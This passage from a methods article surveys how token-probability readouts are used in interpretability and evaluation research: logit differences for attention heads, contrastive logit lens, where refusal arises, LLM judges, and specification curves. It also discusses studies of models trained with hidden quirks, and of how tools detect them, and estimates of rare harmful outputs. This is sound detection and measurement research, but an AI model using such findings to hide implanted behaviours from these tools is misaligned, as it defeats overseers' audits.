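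Later work has largely kept the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it too, and several of the studies below use it or extend it to sets of tokens. But the advice doesn't specify which tokens to compare, and refusal and mood have no natural pair like the two names in the sentence about John and Mary.

### The same heads under 256 pairs of words

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured how far a result about attention heads carries over to other answer words. They used Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which was right. They raised the number of Bs from 50 to 150 and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two words. They called this change the count effect.

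They then searched for a small set of heads that carried this effect, separately for four ways of ordering the letters. Setting the output of 1 to 12 chosen heads to zero removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect. Zeroing random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

They then repeated the experiment with other answer words. The table compares the heads chosen for each new pair with those chosen for "various" and "successful". The last column gives the overlap between the two sets as a Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of five heads that share two have an index of 2/8, or 0.25.

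| Answer words | Effect removed, heads chosen for this pair | Effect removed, original heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 81% | 77% | 0.61 |
| A / B | 86% | 70% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 64% | 38% | 0.24 |

The original heads worked nearly as well for "yes" and "no", but much less well for "cat" and "dog". The 38% for "cat" and "dog" is still far more than random heads achieved, so some of what these heads do isn't tied to particular words.

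A larger scan kept the heads fixed and tested 256 token pairs under each of the four orderings, for 1,024 combinations. The count effect was at least 0.01 logits in 960 of them. The researchers counted the heads as strongly responsible if disabling them removed at least 85% of the effect and patching them reproduced it with a score of at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Only 6% of the combinations met both criteria. In the main experiment, the original pair had met them in three of the four orderings, though that run used a different numerical precision.

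Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that the same heads matter for every readout. The scan shows that strong reuse is rare, but it doesn't show that each pair of words has its own heads. As they point out, heads can still have some influence in a combination that misses the standard.

In another of their experiments, the model read 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and answered yes or no to whether one state had more support. Disabling eight heads chosen using the letter prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Disabling random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and disabling heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The shared heads might weigh evidence, or they might only help to write "yes" and "no". The researchers acknowledge that the result can't separate these explanations,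 because both tasks used the same two words.

The projection was a fairly good guide to which heads mattered. Across 500 sampled sets of heads for each ordering, the summed shares correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of disabling the heads, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effects of patching them. The projection can shorten a search for important heads, but an intervention is still needed to confirm them.

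### Different networks, different top tokens

A researcher can look at which tokens a layer favours instead of choosing words in advance. The plain logit lens often gives uninformative results at middle layers. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model, words like "not" and "more" mostly rank first after both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts one prompt's state from the other's before converting to logits, which cancels what the two prompts share. The top tokens for the difference include "fried", "crispy" and "delicious".

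Tuomi tested how much such tokens depend on the particular network, using five versions of Pythia-410M with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Tuomi gave each network four pairs of prompts, such as one about a wonderful film and one about a terrible film. For the same pair, two networks' top ten tokens had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.08, which means they typically shared one or two tokens. For the film prompts, one network's list began with "capturing" and "relaxation", and another's with "tail" and "tails".

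The concept margin, which measures how much more the difference raises words for the concept than words for its opposite, was much steadier. It was positive for all four pairs in all five networks, with values from 2.8 to 5.9. Tuomi concludes that the networks share the distinction but express it through different tokens, and advises readers to rely on the axis instead of the individual words.

The word the model has just read may inflate the margin in three of the four pairs. The prompts in each of these pairs end in different words ("hot" and "cold", "tomorrow" and "yesterday", "French" and "Japanese"), and Tuomi took the reading at those words. Tuomi warns elsewhere in the paper that a mismatch at that position can overwhelm the reading, and "morrow" appears among the top tokens for the time pair. The film prompts both end in "I", so they avoid this problem, and their margin was also positive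 in every network.

A token list found by scanning a middle layer of one network should be checked again before it is used on another. A list fixed in advance is safer for comparing networks, but it can miss a distinction that a network represents internally but that doesn't yet show in its word predictions.

Tuomi found such a case at the word "dog" in "hot dog". When he compared the phrase with "cold dog" in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the highest-ranked food word came about 60th. Averaging over five comparisons, including "angry dog" and "pet dog", raised a food word to about 20th. A probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns still classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as food with near certainty. The model had encoded the food meaning in a direction that has little effect on its output token scores.

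### The layer where refusal appears

A similar gap affects claims about where refusal arises in a model. Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5 7B, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I", followed by "cannot", "can't" or "don't". The researchers tracked the rank of "sorry" and of the first token of the word after "but I", each at the position where the model was about to write it.

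| Block | "Sorry" ranked first | Refusing word ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| 27 (final) | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

The apparent layer of refusal depends on which word is tracked. Tracking "sorry" would place it at about block 22 or 23. In nine of the ten replies that the paper shows in detail, the refusing word first reached the top between blocks 19 and 27, while the remaining reply didn't fit that range.

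The reading also depends on where in the reply the researcher looks. "Sorry" is the third token and the refusing word is the seventh. By then the model has written an apology and "but", so it is completing a refusal already visible in the text. Howard and colleagues state that these readings don't identify the point where the model decides to refuse.

A trained classifier could distinguish ten kinds of harmful request from the state at the end of the prompt, with an average AUROC of 0.90 at the first block and 0.94 at block 22. Recognizing what kind of harm a request involves isn't the same as deciding to refuse it, but the result shows that relevant information can be present some twenty blocks before any refusal word ranks first.

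### Control sets and alternative sets

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measures how much each component contributes to refusal. It converts the internal state into logits before and after the component acts, and records the change in the score for refusal words relative to compliance words. It then subtracts the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a component that favours refusal equally on all prompts scores zero. By this measure, the MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 instruction-trained models. The finding held under several changes of wording.

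MLPs might write more strongly in every direction, not only toward refusal words. To test this, the researchers repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies and divided the refusal result by the controls' median. A ratio near 1 would mean that the effect was not specific to refusal words.

| Component | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
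| Attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The ratio rose for both components in all 18 pairs of models, and after training it was always higher for the MLPs. This is good evidence that training strengthened something more specific than the MLPs' output in general.

How specific the readout is to refusal depends on the control words. Random nouns differ from refusal words such as "I" and "Sorry" in how common they are and in whether they can begin a reply, so a higher score for the refusal words could mean only that the model is about to start a sentence. Other common openings, such as "The" and "To", would be a stricter control. If the refusal words were no different from 16 control sets, they would still rank first by chance one time in 17, so ranking first in a single model would be weak evidence.

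The researchers also tried other sets of refusal tokens in three of the models. One set contained only "I". Two others contained the three or eight tokens that best separated refusals from other replies in a separate sample. The table gives the total contribution of attention, then of the MLPs.

| Refusal words | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | −0.05 / 12.32 | −1.94 / 16.73 | −1.46 / 18.28 |
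| "I" | 3.84 / 11.10 | 0.47 / 15.39 | −2.19 / 19.57 |
| Best three tokens | 0.47 / 14.65 | −0.52 / 15.40 | −0.83 / 19.50 |
| Best eight tokens | 0.51 / 14.61 | 7.73 / 7.16 | 3.08 / 13.21 |

The MLPs contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is the eight-token list for Qwen3 8B, where attention contributed slightly more. That list includes "illegal", "instructions" and "request". These words describe the topic of a harmful prompt as much as they signal a refusal, and attention may be carrying them over from the prompt. The selection method makes this more likely, because it counted words anywhere in the first eight tokens of a reply, while the score applies only to the first token.

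The claim about depth was more fragile because the models had received different prompt formats, a problem unrelated to the choice of words. In the main analysis, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before instruction training and 64% after it. When the researchers gave six pairs of models identical plain text, the MLPs' total contribution still rose in all six, but the share from the last quarter rose in only two.

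### Choosing and judging with the same tokens

If a researcher picks the component that scores highest on a pair of words and then reports that score as evidence, part of the score will be due to chance. Testing the component on new prompts would reveal that part. The rest may be specific to those two words, which new prompts with the same pair would not reveal.

In the invented model, the part that writes (1, 3) scores 4 on "thrilled" minus "gloomy", and would do so on any new prompt. Suppose a third pair, "glad" and "upset", gives the direction (1, −1). The same part then scores −2, while the part that writes (2, 0) scores 2, so the new words show that the first choice was a poor one, which new prompts alone would not have shown.

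*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* guards against chance results by choosing layers on 50 pairs of prompts and testing them on another 50, but it uses the same refusal words for both. As a better safeguard, it also had the models write full replies, which another model judged. Copying attention outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones raised refusals by Gemma 4 12B from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the original outputs of selected MLPs lowered them to 16. In Qwen3.5 9B, refusals stayed at 29 after the copying and were 31 after the restoration, so there was little for the internal account to explain.

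Circularity also arises, more subtly, when a prediction and its outcome share a readout. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens to predict whether a steering vector will work. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the lens already ranks the correct answer first at a given layer. The steering vector was the average state on prompts with a chosen answer, such as "Europe", minus the average state on other prompts. The outcome was how much adding this vector raised the probability of that same answer.

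Leaving the rescaling aside, the vector's direct push on the answer's logit is

$$w_t \cdot (\bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}) = \bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{other}}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the two groups of prompts that the logit lens shows at that layer. If the lens separates the groups well at a layer, the vector therefore pushes the answer up there, as long as later layers pass the vector along. Billa's explanation that the method works because of this link is sensible, but the link also means that a strong correlation is partly built in.

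Across 23 or 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, the predictor correlated strongly with the steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score zero on both measures. Among concepts where the lens was right on more than 10% of prompts, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two, which could be chance because those models had only 9 and 12 such concepts.

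An accurate lens doesn't guarantee that steering will work, so the results are somewhat informative. For even and odd numbers in Gemma 2 2B, the lens was right on 27% of prompts, but steering raised the answer's probability by less than 0.01. The steering vector was barely aligned with the direction for the word "odd".

A trained probe was worse than the logit lens at choosing a layer to steer. It separated the groups with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but on a test about sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer it selected raised the answer's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. This counts against using probe accuracy to choose a layer. The logit lens may not be needed either, because always steering at the second-to-last layer also gave 0.350. Across the five tests where Billa compared the lens with this fixed choice, the two tied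 on three, and the fixed layer came fairly close on the others.

Written completions offer a partial check on token-set readouts. Billa built a vector from prompts whose answer was "Paris" and others whose answer was "London". Adding it at the recommended layer made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at the middle layer had no effect. This shows that the vector's effect can carry over into fluent text, but "Paris" is the word the vector was built to produce. Asking which river runs past Big Ben would test whether the vector had changed where the model places Big Ben or only made the word "Paris" more likely.

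### Tokens chosen by a judge who knows the answer

In some studies, researchers decide which tokens count after seeing them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* to test interpretability tools on models with known quirks. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. One tool applied the logit lens to the average difference between the trained model's internal states and the original model's. They scored it by adding up the probabilities of the quirk-related tokens among the top 100.

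For two of the other tools, a language model that didn't know the quirk guessed it from the tool's output, and a second model that did know it graded the guess. The token score doesn't require a guess, because the person or model labeling the tokens already knows what to look for.

Knowing which topic to look for can raise a judge's score. Suppose the top 100 tokens for the cake model include "cake" at 0.05, "oven" at 0.04 and "temperature" at 0.06. A strict judge counts only the first two and gets 0.09. A judge thinking of baking also counts "temperature" and gets 0.15, although the word would fit a weather report equally well. A language model can label thousands of tokens cheaply and apply the same instructions to each, but it can consistently accept too many.

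These probabilities don't measure how often the model would produce the words, because they are computed from a difference between two states, and the model would never generate text from such a difference. The researchers also reported the highest of the results from three layers, which favours models whose scores vary a lot between layers.

These problems are less serious for comparisons between models that share a quirk and a judge, which were the study's main purpose. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools could detect it still varied widely with the training method. The quirk was generally much harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. A low token score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a behaviour, because two models can behave alike even when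 the relevant words appear in only one model's internal states.

A researcher can easily measure how generously a judge labels tokens by mixing the top tokens from the trained model with those from an untouched model, hiding which is which, and having the judge label them all for the same quirk. The untouched model's score is the amount that the labelling produces by itself.

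## Deciding whether a token score is good enough, and reporting it

A token score can support a conclusion despite errors, as long as they are too small to overturn it. The amount of error a researcher can tolerate depends on the claim. A token score is the best available measure for some claims, but others require reading what the model writes.

### Small changes and rare replies

Small changes are hard to detect by counting written replies. Suppose an experiment raises a model's refusal rate from 1% to 2%. A researcher needs about 2,300 replies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If refusals reliably begin with a known token, the researcher can detect the change with far fewer runs by measuring that token's probability.

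Accuracy on a knowledge test is coarse in the same way. Qian and colleagues note that a rise in the right answer's probability doesn't improve accuracy until that answer overtakes the others. If the right answer goes from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong one stays at 0.35, the model is marked wrong both times. The right answer's share of the total probability on all the options does show the improvement.

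Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested how small a change in a model first-token probabilities can reveal. They made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models by extra training, adding noise or deleting some of the weights. They sent each model the letter "x" several times and compared the average log-probabilities of the first reply token. This test could detect a single step of extra training. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas a method that compared written replies did so only when half the weights were gone. Over all the altered models, the log-probability test had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for a set of 100 multiple-choice questions and 0.67 for the written replies, though the error margins for the log-probability and multiple-choice tests overlap. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices,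 running the log-probability test hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the written replies and $332 for the multiple-choice questions.

This test detects whether a model has changed, but the response to "x" doesn't show whether the change affects refusals. The study also found that probabilities from commercial services fluctuate between identical requests, because other users' requests and different hardware affect the arithmetic. A researcher who uses such a service should therefore average several requests, and should run the conditions at the same time so that an update to the model halfway through isn't mistaken for an experimental effect.

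Sampling written replies is also a poor way to measure rare behaviour. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. If the chance is one in 10,000, a researcher who collects 100 replies will see no harmful ones 99% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, since both almost always give a count of zero. A model's logits can distinguish them for a single token, but harm usually depends on the whole reply.

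*Estimating Tail Risks* therefore combines probabilities with written replies, using a method called importance sampling. A second model $q$, which misbehaves more readily, writes the replies $y_i$. A judge marks each one as harmful ($h_i = 1$) or not ($h_i = 0$), and the probabilities correct for the second model's readiness:

$$\hat P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

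Here $p$ is the model under study. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely as $p$ to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply.

### Measuring a model or asking it

The best-known argument for measuring probabilities directly comes from linguistics. A researcher can test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or by quoting the phrase and asking the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The tasks ranged from predicting a word to judging whether "Every child have studied" is good English.

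Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model a question, and the two results correlated less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. A question tests both whether the model has learned the grammar and whether it can answer questions about grammar, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model hasn't learned the grammar. This matters most for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and may continue a question instead of answering it.

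However, Hu and Levy scored the questions by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2", rather than having the models write free answers, so both sides of their comparison used token probabilities. Their result supports comparing the probabilities of natural sentences and gives reason for caution about scores built on answer labels.

Later studies have confirmed the finding for smaller models and reversed it for some larger ones. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that direct probabilities were more reliable than questions for judging whether a described event is plausible, in both base and instruction-trained models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on grammar. Direct measurement was more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters,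 but asking the model was more accurate for the rest.

Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model trained from a different random initialization. So a model's answer about a sentence is not a report of the probability it gives that sentence.

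Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case where asking a model to choose between two sentences worked much better than comparing their probabilities. Stress can determine whether a sentence is true. For example, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" mean different things. Pasternak gave 17 models 282 such pairs, with the stress marked by capitals, bold type and similar means. Comparing sentence probabilities beat chance in every model, but the highest score, 95.3%, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose.

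Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write bold or capitalized words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and the comparison between them is noisy. Asking the model to choose avoids this problem because the sentences are in the input. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Asking for a choice then beat sentence probabilities significantly in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with the usual markers.

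The same problem could affect any token set with low coverage.

### The errors of a judge

Written answers show what a user would read, and they are available even for models whose makers hide the probabilities. Berriche and colleagues had to exclude GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their comparison of scoring methods because the services they used did not provide the necessary probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. If a listed word is not among them, a researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable token returned.

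But the replies still have to be classified, and large studies usually use another language model, called a judge, to do this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much results can depend on this step. The study tested six leading models inside several scaffolds, which are programs that split up a task or make the model review its work. An early version detected refusals with keyword patterns, and a later one used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. The two methods agreed poorly over 11,622 replies, with a kappa of 0.35. The keyword patterns would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One measure for a DeepSeek model fell by 14.2 points when scored with the keywords but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge.

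The judge was better but could still be wrong. When Gringras had it label 10,870 replies again, it gave the same label 98.3% of the time. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of sampled replies, a kappa of 0.86. A third, GPT-5.2, reached a kappa of 0.49 on about 50 replies from the same refusal test, in a sample weighted towards long replies. Close agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, since two models can make the same mistake.

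Such errors can also hide part of a real improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.

The correction for sensitivity and specificity also needs separate error rates for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing one set between models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. A then scores 62% and B 67.5%. A researcher who measured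 the judge's errors only on A's answers and used them to correct both scores would get 60% for A and 68% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 5.5 points to about 8.

A token score avoids these errors only until someone checks it against written answers, which again takes human labels or a judge.

### Matching the readout to the claim

| Claim | What suffices | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
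| The model knows something | Probabilities of matched sentences, or of answer letters in swapped orders | One failed method, as evidence of ignorance |
| The model states an opinion | Written answers in several option orders | First-token letters that nobody has compared with written answers |
| The model behaves a certain way towards users | Written replies to the kind of prompts users send | Multiple-choice answers |
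| A component affects the output | A change in a logit difference, for a claim about those tokens | The same change, for a claim about behaviour |

In tests of knowledge, a success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a model reliably prefers the correct member of well-matched pairs, it has learned something that distinguishes them. A failure can come from the test method rather than from missing knowledge. Hu and Levy showed this for tests that ask the model questions, and Pasternak's results show it for tests that compare sentence probabilities. A claim that a model lacks some knowledge is therefore justified only if the model fails both kinds of test.

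Readers also shouldn't mistake a token's probability for the model's estimate of how likely an event is. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that different uses of a language model call for different and possibly conflicting output probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and the question is "Will it rain?" A model that gives the best single answer should put nearly all its probability on "Yes". A model that imitates how people reply might put 0.5 on "Yes", because many people would say they don't know. Neither probability is an estimate of the chance of rain. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability as part of its answer.

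As the WMDP experiments showed, multiple-choice answers can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves towards users. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 70 questions that push a model to agree with the user's opinion. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted most often, at 57%, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus resisted 75% of the time and GPT-5.2 60%, so someone choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on the format. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open-ended ones.

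Researchers studying a model's internals can rely on token scores for most of their work. They can use a logit difference to find the few components that matter, then test those components with other word pairs and, if the claim is about behaviour, with full replies.

### Running every defensible choice

Even after choosing the right readout, a researcher has several reasonable token sets to choose from and several ways of combining the tokens. Trying them all and reporting only the most striking result will mislead readers. But a researcher who tries only one combination won't know whether the result depends on that choice.

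The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson proposed a remedy called specification curve analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. A specification is one complete set of choices. According to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), researchers explicitly define the reasonable specifications, plot all the estimates in order of size, and show the choices behind each one. The method is one kind of multiverse analysis.

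The method suits token scores because one saved set of logits works for every token set and aggregation rule. The model has to run again only if the prompt changes, such as when the labels are swapped.

Gringras applied the method to language models' benchmark scores rather than to token sets. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety in all 18 specifications of the main analysis, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. The odds of a safe answer with the scaffold were 0.51 to 0.73 times the odds without it. In a broader analysis, 249 of 256 specifications also showed lower measured safety, and 233 were individually significant.

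A high count of significant specifications doesn't imply a large effect. A different scaffold was significant in 15 of the 18 specifications, but its overall effect was only 0.8 percentage points, which Gringras had defined in advance as negligible. A specification curve also reflects only the choices that the analyst varied, and the main analysis left out the choice between keywords and a judge, which mattered so much to the exploratory findings.

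Researchers disagree about what the spread means. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an estimate-centred reading, which treats the collection of estimates as the result, from a specification-centred one, which examines how the choices affect the result. It argues that the usual plots make the second reading difficult. The second is more useful for token scores because it identifies the choice that needs further checking. When there are too many specifications for one plot, it helps to split them by the most important choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does this with 960 combinations, plotting separate curves for each method of classifying text, one of which is a language model.

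### Nine positive results out of twelve

Suppose a researcher has built a steering vector meant to make a chatbot agree with users more. Each test question offers "agree" and "disagree" as options A and B. Before running anything, the researcher lists three token sets, two aggregation rules and two label orders. The first set contains each letter with and without a space, the second adds the lower-case forms, and the third also adds "Yes" and "No". The invented results below show the average change in the score for agreeing over disagreeing when the vector is added.

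| Token set | Rule | "Agree" is A | "Agree" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spellings | Sum | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Two spellings | Mean | +0.46 | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| Four spellings | Sum | +0.52 | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| Four spellings | Mean | +0.40 | −0.06 | +0.17 |
| Four spellings and words | Sum | +0.48 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Four spellings and words | Mean | +0.27 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

Nine of the 12 results are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. All 12 use the same questions and the same vector, the six results in each column come from the same runs, and the larger sets contain the smaller ones. If the results were 12 independent coin flips, nine or more would be positive 7% of the time. If the six results in a column always had the same sign, there would be only two coin flips, and nine or more results would be positive 25%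 of the time.

The count also depends on how finely the researcher divides the choices. Adding four more token sets almost identical to the first, scored by the sum in both orders, would probably bring the count to 17 out of 20 without any new evidence.

Every result in the table is higher when "agree" is A, so the vector also favours the letter A, by about 0.2. Measurements from a single label order are therefore biased, and the averages in the last column are the results to interpret. All six averages are positive, from 0.09 to 0.30.

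The researcher can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the changes. For each question, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the runs with and without the vector. A swap reverses the sign of all that question's changes. The researcher then recalculates the six averages and takes their median. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of these medians that are at least as large as the original median. The test accounts for dependence among a question's results because it swaps them together.

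If the p-value is small, the researcher may claim that the vector shifted the first-token preference towards agreeing on questions like these, whichever listed set or rule is used. The researcher can also report the size of the shift. For a question where the two sides started level, the summed scores imply that the share for agreeing rose from 50% to about 57%. It would be wrong to call the effect 75% likely to be real, or to call the range from 0.09 to 0.30 a confidence interval. The researcher would need to examine written replies to learn whether users would notice more agreement.

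### Learning the readout from data

A researcher can avoid choosing words by training a classifier on the whole next-token distribution. *Do Stop Me Now* does this with about 3,000 chats in four classes: refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. It records the log-probabilities for the first reply token of each chat. A nearest-neighbour classifier then assigns a new chat the majority class of the three recorded chats with the most similar log-probabilities.

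The classifier was right 99.4% to 99.8% of the time for five open models, including two reasoning models given an empty reasoning block. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which return only the top 20 tokens, it was right 97.4% and 97.9% of the time.

Those figures measure how well the classifier identifies the class of the prompt, since nobody labelled the replies. Every chat ending in a request from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, counted as a refusal, whether or not the model refused. Requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, counted as conversation. As with the refusal metric, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones isn't the same as detecting refusal.

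The way the chats were made may also have raised the accuracy. Each harmful request appears twice, once alone and once after a harmless exchange. The classifier was tested on a fifth of the chats at a time, and the paper doesn't mention keeping these pairs together. With a random split, the other chat containing the same request would be among the recorded examples about 80% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour method is especially good at matching such pairs.

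Some evidence does point to refusal itself. The dataset includes chats in which a legitimate request follows a harmful one. These are labelled as conversation, so detecting a harmful topic earlier in the chat isn't enough to classify them correctly. Some Alpaca requests had lost the text they referred to, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. These landed near the refusals, presumably because the model was about to explain that it couldn't help. They were labelled as conversation, so the classifier may have been penalized for correct answers. When the system prompt forbade giving a recipe for Black Forest cake, a request for the recipe moved towards the refusals on a two-dimensional map of the data. This is only one harmless request, but the paper says that others gave similar results.

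A better test would label the written replies and keep related chats on the same side of the split. It would include harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Training a second classifier on only the text of the prompts would show how much can be predicted from the topic. If the second classifier does equally well, the probabilities add nothing. It would also be useful to compare the original classifier with the probability of "I" alone, because a classifier that can't beat one token doesn't justify collecting data to train it. Each model also needs its own classifier, since vocabularies differ.

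### A reporting checklist

A report of a token score should give readers enough to recompute it and to see where it might fail:

- The exact token IDs on each side, the model and tokenizer versions, the aggregation rule, and the full prompt down to any final space. For a commercial service, add the dates and the number of top tokens it returned.
- Coverage in every condition, including the baseline, with the most probable tokens that the score leaves out.
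- Agreement with written answers, separately for each condition, with the number of replies checked and who or what labelled them. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than a single agreement rate.
- Results for every token set and rule listed in advance, including those that weakened the finding, with any later additions marked.
- Results for each label order as well as their average, and the share of answers that changed with the swap.
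- The same score for control sets and, in steering or patching experiments, for random directions or components.
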